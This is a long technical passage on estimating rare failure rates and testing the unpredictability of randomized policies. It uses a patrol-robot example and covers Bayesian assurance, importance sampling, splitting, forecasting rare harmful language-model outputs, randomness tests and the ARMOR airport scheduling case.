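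Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the majority decide, but the teams may make the same mistakes. If each version failed independently once in 100,000 hours, two would fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if joint failures really happen once in ten million hours, this calculated rate is more than 300 times too low, and a century of testing will probably reveal no joint failures.

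Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If a tester knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours, it has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. A development method's good record adds little assurance, because by the same reasoning a method that has succeeded in all of its first ten projects has a 92% chance of succeeding in the next.

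Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can simulate quickly, and the patrol robot may qualify because it makes only one run a night. If a simulated patrol takes a tenth of a second, 100 computers can complete three billion in five weeks. The main doubt is then the simulator's accuracy. If it leaves out a wet floor that makes the robot skid into the bay once in a million nights, three billion successful runs will support a bound that is 1,000 times too low. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that fast computers have made very long tests feasible, but warn that errors in the test software or in judging the results now limit what those tests can show.

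### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Bayesian inference can combine test results with other evidence, such as a review of the robot's code. It normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people know enough to choose one, and when a test produces no failures, an arbitrary choice can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most some target ε. It uses the prior that gives the least favorable conclusion among all those consistent with that belief.

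For a test without failures, the least favorable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n successful runs, the confidence that the failure rate is within the limit is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this to self-driving cars. Ordinarily, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million such miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

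For the patrol robot, 90% prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻¹¹ reduces the number of required runs from three billion to about 755 million. That is still far too many for a physical robot.

A single failure can greatly increase the number of test miles the conservative method requires. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the assessor with 90% confidence needs 3.88 billion miles, while a Bayesian who initially treats all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. The assessor needs more because, under what is now the least favorable prior, a car that meets the target is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

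The bound may be false if the reviewers had no good reason for their 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this figure on how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults. They also show that no number of successful runs can support a bound below ε, because the stated belief doesn't specify how likely lower rates are.

Poor records can also undermine the method. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs of a safety monitor's failures that don't distinguish false alarms from missed hazards can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

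### Making failures more common with importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more likely during the test and corrects for this afterward. The tester first chooses an altered distribution q, under which failures are more common than under the original distribution p. The tester then runs the system under q and gives each failed run x a weight of

w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

If the alteration makes a particular failure 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs, including the successful ones.

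Suppose the robot enters the forklift bay only if it draws a wrong turn at three junctions in a row, each with a probability of 0.001. The failure rate is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The tester raises each probability to 0.5, so one run in eight now fails, with a weight of (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹. If 125 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimate is

125 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁹.

The standard error is about 8% of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need about 143 billion runs for the same precision. In this example the tester could multiply the three probabilities instead, but importance sampling also works when failures can happen in too many ways to list.

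#### How a poor choice hides a failure

Suppose the robot also has a one-in-a-million chance each night of leaving its charging station through a side door that opens into the bay. The true failure rate is then about one in a million. If the tester doesn't know about the door and leaves its probability unchanged, there is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 runs will use it. In that case, the estimate will still be about one in a billion, with an apparent standard error of about 8%.

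In theory the method is still unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average over many repetitions of the test. But here the average depends on about one repetition in 8,000, in which the robot uses the door in a run that the tester's changes made unusually unlikely. Such a repetition gives an estimate of about 0.8%, while nearly all the others give estimates 1,000 times too low. If the altered distribution gives the door a probability of zero, the estimate stays wrong however many runs the tester makes.

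A common safeguard is to draw some runs from the original distribution. If 10% of runs come from it, no run's weight can exceed 10, which limits how much any single run can distort the estimate. But 100 runs from the original distribution would almost certainly miss the side door too. A tester who can read the policy should raise every small probability in it, including those that look harmless.

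When testers don't know which conditions cause failures, they can use software to search for them first. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a method that learns the approximate boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The method then tests heavily near that boundary, mixes in ordinary conditions and computes an upper limit on the failure rate. In simulations of a car's cruise control and a drone, it gave tighter limits than ordinary sampling. The limits are valid only if the simulator is realistic and the assumed mix of operating conditions is correct.

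#### Reweighting the policy or the world

A policy's own draws are easier to reweight than events in its surroundings. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities, π(a | s), and the world's transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a). If the tester replaces π with an altered policy π′ and leaves the world alone, the world's probabilities cancel, and the weight is

w = Π π(a | s) / π′(a | s),

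multiplied over all the actions in the run. A tester with access to the policy can calculate this exactly without knowing how often pallets block an aisle.

A tester who makes stray pallets more common has to know their true frequency. If pallets block each aisle on 2% of nights and the tester believes the figure is 1%, a failure that requires one blocked aisle gets half its proper weight, and a failure that requires three independently blocked aisles gets an eighth.

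Even when the probabilities are known, the effects of small changes to them can accumulate over a long run. Suppose a robot chooses left or right with equal probability at 100 junctions, and the tester changes every choice to 60% left. The weights that correct for this change then vary so much that 1,000 altered runs give only about as much precision as 17 ordinary ones when estimating something unrelated to those turns. The tester should therefore alter only the choices that make failure more likely.

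This method suits language models because a tester can calculate the probability of a whole reply from the probabilities of its tokens. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that ordinary tests miss many requests that can produce harmful replies. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply when the model answered each one 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.

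Angell and colleagues then sampled from an altered version of each model that was more likely to comply, and reweighted the replies. Their results generally matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies.

Their smallest estimates are harder to trust. For one request to the model Phi-4, they estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check against their sample of 10,000 ordinary replies. Rewording the request raised the estimate to 0.15%, so we can infer little about one wording from a bound for another. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and its estimates include any errors by the automated judge that labels the replies.

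### Copying runs that come close to failure

Splitting finds rare failures without changing any probabilities. The tester divides the path to failure into stages and copies the runs that get furthest. If reaching each stage requires reaching the one before, the failure rate is the product of the probabilities of moving from one stage to the next.

For example, the tester could measure how close the robot comes to the forklift bay and set nine stages, the last of which is entering it. Suppose each run has a one in ten chance of reaching the next stage. Of 1,000 initial runs, about 100 reach the first stage. The tester makes ten copies of each of these from the moment it reached the stage and continues them with fresh random seeds. After nine rounds, the estimated probability of entering the bay is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, from about 9,000 partial runs. If the copies behave independently,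 the standard error is about 28% of the estimate.

Splitting requires a simulator that can save and restore its exact state, but the tester doesn't need to know any probabilities. It therefore works for pallets as well as for the policy's random draws, as long as the simulator produces pallets at realistic rates.

This test would also miss the side door, because the initial 1,000 runs would almost certainly not include it and every later copy would start after the robot had left its charging station. More generally, the estimate will probably be too low if some failures begin in runs that look safe by the chosen measure.

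Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated the probability that a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, for tokens where this probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling over input texts often found no inputs that produced the rarest tokens, so it gave an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead split on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

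Splitting was less biased than the best earlier method in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate in the two-layer model. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it could do better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety test might. Parulekar and Liu's estimates also depend on a fitted distribution of activations. If that distribution is wrong, the estimates can be biased no matter how many samples the software draws.

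### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

Adaptive stress testing, which engineers first used on an aircraft collision avoidance system, searches for the most likely way a system can fail. The search software controls the chance events in a simulation and learns, usually through reinforcement learning, which ones lead to failure. Its score rises when it causes a failure, comes close to one or uses likely events.

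The score for likelihood is often the sum of the events' log probabilities. In the forklift example, three wrong turns score ln 10⁻⁹ = −20.7, and the side door scores ln 10⁻⁶ = −13.8. If the search tries both, it will report the side door, the more urgent problem to fix.

One confirmed failure shows that a policy breaks a hard constraint. For a soft constraint, the tester needs the total probability of all failures, and the probability of a single failing path is only a lower bound on that total. If 10,000 different failing paths each have a probability of 10⁻⁸, the failure rate is 10⁻⁴, which is 10,000 times the probability of any one path.

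A search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate, because it may have missed failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds that a search can find failures too rare to matter in use. A search can still help estimate how often failures happen, because a tester can use the failures it finds to choose an altered distribution for importance sampling.

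### Extrapolating with a normal distribution

Some methods estimate the probability of a failure that never occurred in the test. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) estimates how often small random changes to an input, such as noise in a photograph, make a neural network misclassify it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes the steps of RoMA and proposes using it in regulation.

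RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of an input and, for each copy, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they don't, it applies a transformation to bring them closer to normal and tests again. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the score would exceed a chosen threshold.

Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5, six standard deviations above the average. A normal distribution then gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹. RoMA could produce this estimate from 1,000 samples, but those samples provide almost no evidence about scores that far from the average. If one alteration in a million triggers a fault that produces a score of 0.9, there is a 99.9% chance that the 1,000 samples will miss it. The sampled scores will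 then still look normal, and the estimate will be about 1,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow region of failures could falsely certify an unsafe system.

The normality test often rejects the scores of language models when the altered inputs contain random typing errors. Levy and Perl say that RoMA can't give a formal guarantee in such cases, although its estimates may still be accurate. In one comparison, it estimated that a model withstood 94.44% of alterations, and the exact figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small when more than 5% of alterations cause failures, as they did here, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure limit of 10⁻⁹.

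gRoMA, an extension of RoMA, averages the results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. Levy and Perl suggest using the inequality to plan a test for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence. An error margin that small would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, hundreds of millions of times the three billion runs the ordinary test needs. RoMA also covers only random alterations, so its estimates don't apply when an opponent chooses the worst one.

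### Forecasting rare language-model behaviors

Language model developers face a similar problem because users send far more requests than any test contains. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviors nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use.

Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare unwanted behaviors by measuring the probability that the model will show the behavior in response to each test request. A few requests usually have much higher probabilities than the rest, and these highest probabilities tend to grow predictably with the number of requests.

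The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. They estimate that factor from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose one request in 100 has a probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. Then −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor for two more tenfold steps reduces it to 3.9, so the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 requests is about 2%. If the second measurement had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast would have been about 6%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that relying on so few requests makes their forecasts sensitive to which ones are in the test.

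They generated 100,000 requests for information about each of several dangerous substances, and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed probabilities, which relies on an assumption much like RoMA's.

| Forecast of the riskiest request | Power law for the highest values | Normal distribution for all values |
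|---|---|---|
| Typical size of error | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The power-law forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so a minority of very bad forecasts caused most of the large typical error. The normal distribution did worse because it fits the bulk of the data, which can be a poor guide to the extremes. In forecasting the share of requests that would exceed a given probability, the normal distribution had a typical error of a factor of 2,000 or more, compared with about six for the power law.

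Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but excludes other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. Their forecasts of whether any request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts with their importance sampling estimates. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the set at random, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both parts. That would make the task easier than predicting the response to a new kind of request.

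The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also assume that future requests will resemble those in the test. People trying to misuse a model will change their requests when they learn what works, so the highest probabilities may rise much faster than the power law predicts.

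## Checking that the policy is still unpredictable

A patrol robot that takes the same safe route every night can pass every safety test by staying out of the forklift bay and reaching its checkpoints, but burglars who have watched it for a week know where it will be. Safety tests can even favor such a robot. Suppose a robot has five routes and never misses a checkpoint on route A, but misses one on 2% of the nights it takes any other route. Its failure rate is lowest if it always takes route A.

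A robot can lose its randomness by accident. A software update may make it restart with the same seed each evening, so it always draws the same route. A new shield may block all but two routes, or staff may routinely cancel a route they dislike. A tester who supplies fresh seeds in a simulator won't notice the repeated seed or the canceled routes, so tests of unpredictability need records of the robot's actual patrols.

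### Comparing observed routes with the intended distribution

The simplest check compares how often the robot took each route with how often it should have. The chi-square test combines the differences into one number,

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ,

where Oᵢ is the number of nights on which the robot took route i, and Eᵢ is the number expected from the intended probabilities. Suppose the robot should choose each of five routes with probability 0.2, and over 100 nights it takes them 30, 22, 18, 16 and 14 times. The expected count is 20 for each, so

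χ² = (10² + 2² + 2² + 4² + 6²) / 20 = 8.0.

With five routes, a robot that works as intended exceeds 9.49 in only 5% of tests, so this robot passes.

The pass is weak evidence, because a robot that takes one route on 30% of nights and splits the rest evenly among the other four would also pass about half the time. Detecting that bias with 90% probability takes about 250 nights.

Testing a longer list of routes takes more nights, but not in proportion to its length. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, measure the gap between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the robot with the 30% favorite, this distance is ½ × (0.1 + 4 × 0.025) = 0.1. A tester needs √n/ε² runs, up to a constant factor, to tell whether a policy with n possible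 outcomes matches a known distribution or differs from it by at least ε.

Estimating the whole distribution to the same accuracy takes on the order of n/ε² samples. With 10,000 routes and ε = 0.1, the formula for testing gives 10,000 samples and the formula for estimating gives one million. A tester can therefore discover that a distribution is wrong long before learning which routes are too common.

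Diakonikolas and colleagues also worked out the cost of greater certainty. Repeating a test and taking the majority verdict multiplies the number of runs by about log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of error. They prove that a number of order

[√(n log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ)] / ε²

is enough, and that no test can do better. For 10,000 routes and an error probability of one in a million, this multiplies the runs by about four instead of 14.

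When all routes should be equally likely, the test by Diakonikolas and colleagues calculates the distance between the observed shares and equal shares. They proved that this can work even with fewer runs than routes, which other researchers had assumed was impossible. After 1,000 nights, a robot with 10,000 routes has left at least 9,000 unused, so the distance is at least 0.9 even if the robot works perfectly. But the distance is still measurably smaller for a robot with equal probabilities than for one whose probabilities are far from equal.

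A tester checking whether an update changed the distribution may have only samples from the old and new versions. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) shows that detecting a difference of size ε between two distributions over n outcomes takes on the order of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or √n/ε² runs, whichever is larger. For a million routes and ε = 0.1, these expressions are about 215,000 and 100,000.

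These numbers quickly become impractical. Fremont and Seshia's patrolling drone had at least 450 billion possible flights, for which √n/ε² is about 67 million. A tester can instead group the behaviors, for example by the hour at which the robot reaches the loading door, and test the distribution over those few groups.

### What repeated routes reveal

When the list of routes is long, a tester can learn something from how often the robot repeats itself. *Instance-optimal estimation of L2-norm* (2026) uses the term collision norm for the probability that two independent samples match. For routes with probabilities pᵢ, it is

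c = Σ pᵢ².

With m routes, c is at least 1/m, and it equals 1/m only if all the routes are equally likely. *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator* (2020) gives a test based on this fact. The tester calculates the share of all pairs of nights that have matching routes and rejects the policy if that share is too far above 1/m. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) proves that any test for equal probabilities needs at least as many samples as this one, up to a constant factor.

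Suppose the robot should choose each night from 1,000 equally likely routes. A record of 100 nights contains 4,950 pairs of nights, so about five pairs should match. If 50 match, the match rate is about 1%, ten times too high. The tester knows from this that the robot favors some routes, even though the robot has not used most of the 1,000.

The match rate says much less about the likeliest route, whose probability is what the owner's cap limits. Let p_max be that probability. Since no pᵢ exceeds p_max, Σ pᵢ² is at most p_max Σ pᵢ, which equals p_max. And since p_max² is one of the terms in Σ pᵢ², it can't exceed the sum. Therefore

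c ≤ p_max ≤ √c.

If the match rate is 1%, the most likely route has a probability between 1% and 10%. The robot may have 100 equally likely routes, or it may take one route on almost 10% of nights and spread the other nights over a huge number of routes.

Under the owner's cap of 0.2, the robot complies if its true match rate is at most 0.04 and doesn't comply if the rate is above 0.2. Anything in between is inconclusive. For example, five equally likely routes meet the cap exactly and have a match rate of 0.2, but at that rate the bound also allows a favorite route with a probability of up to 0.45. A tester who finds too many matches should therefore count how often the most common route occurs.

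Estimating the match rate precisely can also take a long time. *Generalized Uniformity Testing* (2017) gives a method that works even when the number of possible routes is unknown. The tester keeps sampling until a fixed number of pairs match, then divides that number by the total number of pairs. With the constants in the paper's proof, an estimate within 40% of the true value requires about 254,000 matching pairs, which would take about 7,000 nights at a match rate of 1%. Fewer nights may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

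### Training a predictor on past patrols

A robot that takes routes 1 to 5 in order, then starts again, will take each route exactly 20 times in 100 nights. Its chi-square value is zero, the best possible score, but burglars will soon know every future route. (A tester might notice that the score is too good, since a properly random robot has only about one chance in 7,000 of such equal counts.)

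To find patterns over time, the tester can train a program to guess the next route. Kelsey, McKay and Turan developed such predictors for the noise sources that supply randomness to cryptographic software in *Predictive Models for Min-Entropy Estimation* (2015). At each step, the program predicts the next output from all the earlier ones, sees the true output, records whether it guessed right and updates its model. It never sees an output before guessing it, so a good score can't come from memorizing the test data.

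*How Random is Your RNG?* describes three simple predictors. One guesses the most common value among the last 64. Another looks for a fixed delay of up to 128 steps after which values tend to repeat, so it would recognize the robot's five-night cycle. The third keeps several Markov models, which predict the next value from the most recent ones, and uses whichever has done best so far. Researchers have also trained machine-learning models, including those Blanco-Romero (2024) discusses, to guess the next bits in a generator's output.

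Under the owner's cap, no route has a probability above 0.2 given the earlier nights, so no predictor can be right more than 20% of the time on average. If the robot meets the cap, a predictor has at most a 1.1% chance of guessing correctly on 30 or more of 100 nights.

A general predictor can be slow to find a weak pattern. Suppose the robot chooses evenly among its routes but never takes the same one two nights in a row. It still takes each route 20% of the time in the long run, but the best possible predictor is right 25% of the time. Telling 25% from 20%, with 5% error probabilities, takes about 750 nights. A tester who suspects this rule can look for repeats instead, because a properly random robot has only a 4.4% chance of going 15 nights without one.

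Brief lapses are also easy to miss in an average. Kelsey and colleagues therefore distinguish global predictability, the share of correct guesses over a long record, from local predictability, which they estimate from the longest run of correct guesses. Suppose a power cut makes the robot replay an old sequence of routes, and the predictor guesses correctly ten nights in a row. Over a year, this adds about eight correct guesses to the 73 expected, which could easily be luck. But if the robot meets the cap, the chance of ten correct guesses in a row at any point in the year is less than 1 in 27,000.

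The predictor should also have the information that burglars have. If the robot takes the shortest route whenever its battery is low, and burglars can see its charging light, a predictor that knows only past routes may miss the pattern. A low score is evidence only against patterns that the predictor could have learned from its data.

### Measuring the damage from a best response

To measure how much harm an opponent can do by predicting the policy, the tester works out the opponent's best response and how often it succeeds. Prediction scores and chi-square tests don't measure this harm. For example, if two routes differ only in which side of a shelf the robot passes, favoring one may not help burglars, but a chi-square test with enough data will still reject the robot.

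In the two-gate example, a guard who stands at one gate 60% of the time, instead of tossing a fair coin, lowers the interception rate against a best response from 50% to 40%. The loss of ten percentage points is the policy's exploitability. In general, if v* is the best result that any policy can guarantee, and v(σ, τ) is the result of policy σ against strategy τ, then

exploitability(σ) = v* − min over τ of v(σ, τ).

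An intruder can exploit this bias with much less evidence than a tester needs to detect it. A tester who doesn't know which gate the guard favors needs about 320 nights to tell a 60% bias from a fair coin, with a 5% chance of each type of error. An intruder who watches for just 25 nights, and then tries the gate where the guard stood less often, will choose the right gate about 85% of the time, so the guard intercepts such intruders only 43% of the time. A policy can therefore lose much of its value before any statistical test detects a problem.

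With two gates, the tester only has to check two strategies. For a larger system, a model checker can compute the attacker's best response exactly if the policy is known and the model is small enough. Otherwise the tester has to search for a damaging strategy, often by training an artificial attacker.

*Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (Ward, Bott and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams of patrol robots. The attacker must spend 30, 90 or 180 seconds at a location without a robot visiting it. It can see where every robot is and how long each location has gone unvisited. A neural network starts untrained and learns, during the time available, which moments would have been safe for an attack. The attacker waits until at least half of its time has passed and further delay would risk running out of time, then attacks at the first opportunity that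 the network predicts will succeed.

Ward and colleagues tested this attacker on recordings of four patrol strategies in a simulator, using three maps and teams of 1 to 12 robots. They compared it with an attacker that chose a random time and place, an older learning program, and an imaginary attacker that could foresee every move.

| Time available | Random attack | Older learner | New learner | Foresees every move |
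|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 53% succeed | 47% | 60% | 94% |
| 20 minutes | 53% | 51% | 71% | 96% |
| 60 minutes | 52% | 56% | 76% | 97% |

The new learner showed that watching the robots helped an attacker a great deal. A tester who had only the older learner might have concluded that it hardly helped. The best attack found therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and a failed search may just mean that the search was poor. The attacker that foresees every move gives an upper bound on how often any attack can succeed, but this bound is very pessimistic for a randomized patrol because a real attacker can't know future random draws.

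The new learner succeeded most often, 74% of the time, against robots that chose each next location at random. The best of the other three strategies held it to 64%. Ward and colleagues explain that the random patrol sometimes left large areas with no robot nearby for long periods, which both learners could exploit without predicting any particular move. They conclude that a patrol designed against intelligent attackers also needs to cover its area efficiently, even if that makes it somewhat more predictable.

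The search should also include simple attacks. Ward and colleagues recorded three real robots patrolling an office at random, in 25 periods of 20 minutes each. For attacks lasting 30 seconds, the neural network succeeded in 92% of periods, while an attacker that struck as soon as a robot left a location succeeded in all of them. Twenty-five periods are too few to firmly conclude which attacker is better, but the simple rule takes almost no effort to try.

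### Predictable sequences that pass every test

Suppose the robot's designer seeds its random number generator with the date. The routes will have the right frequencies, no ordinary predictor will beat chance, and an attacker trained on past patrols will find nothing to exploit. But burglars who have a copy of the software can enter tomorrow's date and read off tomorrow's route. Tests of the generator's output can't rule this out, because a good pseudorandom sequence looks random to everyone except those who know the seed.

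The best-known collection of output tests comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It applies 15 tests to a sequence of bits, typically a million long, to look for problems such as too many ones or repeated patterns. NIST (2010) warns that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator for a particular use. Saarinen, in *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, calls the collection harmful because very weak generators pass it. Standard cryptographic algorithms pass even with no secret seed.

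Some of Saarinen's examples come from the NIST document, which includes several generators for reference. One makes each new bit 1 if the previous bit differs from the one 127 places back, and 0 if they match. Its output has good statistical properties and takes an extremely long time to repeat, but anyone who records 127 consecutive bits can calculate all the rest.

Another reference generator has only about two billion possible internal states, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. If the patrol robot used it to choose among five routes, each night's route would rule out about four fifths of the remaining states. After 20 nights, almost certainly only one state would fit the observed routes, and burglars could use it to predict every later patrol.

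The tests can also miss a deliberate attack. Randomized smoothing measures how reliable a model's prediction is by adding random noise to the input. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) shows that an attacker can undermine this method by replacing the noise generator with one that still passes NIST's tests at their default settings.

In 2022, NIST decided to revise the collection and reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. According to a February 2025 update to NIST (2022), work on the new draft had not started.

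A tester therefore also needs evidence about where the seed comes from and who can learn it. Saarinen recommends reviewing the generator's design to confirm that it starts with enough true randomness, that adding fresh randomness later is secure, and that nobody can work out the internal state from the output. A tester can check that the algorithm is implemented correctly by giving it chosen inputs and comparing the results with published answers.

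The true randomness usually comes from physical noise, such as small fluctuations in a circuit. NIST has a separate recommendation for testing these sources. Saarinen argues that testers should have access to the raw noise and a mathematical model of how the device produces it, because later processing can make even poor noise look random. A tester who relied only on the 15 output tests could therefore accept a worthless generator. Good physical sources often fail those tests because their raw output is uneven, so the tester could also reject a sound source.

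For the patrol robot, the reviewer would check that each restart gets a fresh seed, and that neither the maintenance staff nor the robot's network connection can reveal it. Logs need the same protection, because a saved seed that helps a tester replay last month's patrols also lets anyone who steals the log calculate next month's if the generator is still running from that seed.

### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

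The best-documented case of a randomized security policy in use is ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), a program that schedules vehicle checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. Researchers at the University of Southern California developed it with the airport police, who began using it for checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols that November. ScienceBlog's *Security from chaos* reports that the airport took over the software after a six-month trial.

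The earlier schedules were easy to learn. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), the police had set up one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and followed a fixed, repeating sequence. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) adds that officers had made random changes to the cycle but had never used the same checkpoint two days in a row.

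#### The game and its weights

ARMOR models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. The police lead by choosing a probability for each possible schedule. The attacker knows these probabilities, but not which schedule will be drawn, and picks the target with the best expected outcome for the attacker. The game is Bayesian, meaning that the police don't know which of several types of attacker they face. Each type, such as a well-funded group or an amateur, has its own payoffs and its own probability. The program looks for the schedule probabilities that give the police the best average result when every type makes its best response.

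Security experts supply the payoffs. For a checkpoint, these depend on the damage an attacker could do by using that road, the attacker's capabilities, and how likely officers are to catch the attacker in that road's traffic. Jain and colleagues give an example in which an attacker gains 30 from an unguarded target and loses 10 at a guarded one. If the police guard it with probability p, the attacker expects to gain

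30(1 − p) − 10p = 30 − 40p.

Suppose the attacker would gain only 10 from a second target if it is unguarded and would still lose 10 if it is guarded, and the police can guard one target at a time. If they split their time evenly, the attacker chooses the first target and expects to gain 10. If they guard the first target two thirds of the time and the second one third, the attacker expects to gain 3.3 from either. Splitting time evenly therefore wastes protection on the less valuable target. A chi-square test of the weighted schedule has to compare how often each target was guarded with these probabilities of two thirds and one third.

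Jain and colleagues calculated that three dog teams assigned with ARMOR's weights gave better protection than six assigned with equal probabilities. The police's average payoff was 1.11 with the three teams and −1.47 with the six.

#### Overrides and alerts

Officers sometimes have information that ARMOR lacks, so the program lets them require or forbid a checkpoint. Pita, Jain and colleagues show in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* how this can make the checkpoints predictable. Their example has two checkpoints and three roads. Roads A and B lead to valuable targets and road C doesn't, so the program might choose A and B with probability 70%, A and C with 15%, and B and C with 15%. If an officer forbids a checkpoint on C, the program always chooses A and B.

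Frequent overrides can replace the computed strategy with a different one. ARMOR warns officers when they require a combination with a very low probability or forbid one with a high probability, but it leaves the decision to them. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts don't resolve subtler interactions between the overrides and the strategy.

Asking the program for a new draw can have a similar effect. Jain and colleagues say that users can do this but rarely do. Suppose officers found road C inconvenient:

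| What officers do | A and B | Schedules that include C |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every draw | 70% | 30% |
| Forbid C on half of days | 85% | 15% |
| Draw again once whenever C comes up | 91% | 9% |
| Always forbid C | 100% | 0% |

A test of the software would find nothing wrong, because each new draw is properly random. A chi-square test of the checkpoints officers actually set up would have about a 90% chance of detecting the habit of drawing again after two months. Jain et al. and Taylor et al. both report that, in practice, officers chose not to modify ARMOR's schedules.

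#### How researchers evaluated it

Most of the numerical evidence comes from the game model. In one case with a single checkpoint, Pita and colleagues calculated an expected payoff of −1.72 for ARMOR and −2.112 for equal probabilities. Such comparisons assume that the experts' payoff estimates are right and that attackers respond optimally. ARMOR chooses the best strategy under those same assumptions, so its higher payoff is unsurprising.

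Taylor and colleagues therefore describe tests that change the assumptions. When they quadrupled the police's penalty for a successful attack, the strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. But they caution that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

Jain and colleagues also simulated an attacker who spends up to 100 days looking for patterns in the sequence of checkpoints. They compared ARMOR with a repeating cycle and with a random schedule that never used the same checkpoint two days in a row. The attacker could exploit the patterns in both, and ARMOR gave the police a better average payoff. The simulation combines a predictor test with a search for a damaging response, although a more capable attacker might have found more to exploit.

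In laboratory experiments, people played a game in which they tried to steal treasure from pirates whose guards followed different schedules. Players earned money according to their success. ARMOR's schedules did better than schedules with equal probabilities in every condition, whether players could observe the guards' strategy perfectly or not at all. However, the players may not have behaved like real attackers, and the researchers later found schedules that did better than ARMOR's against some players by exploiting their mistakes.

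Records from the airport are harder to interpret. Officers at checkpoints detected 30 drug-related offenses in 2008, compared with four in the 15 months before ARMOR. But the number of checkpoints also changed, and Taylor and colleagues say a larger security budget had allowed the police to run several at once. More checkpoints would probably have found more offenses under any schedule.

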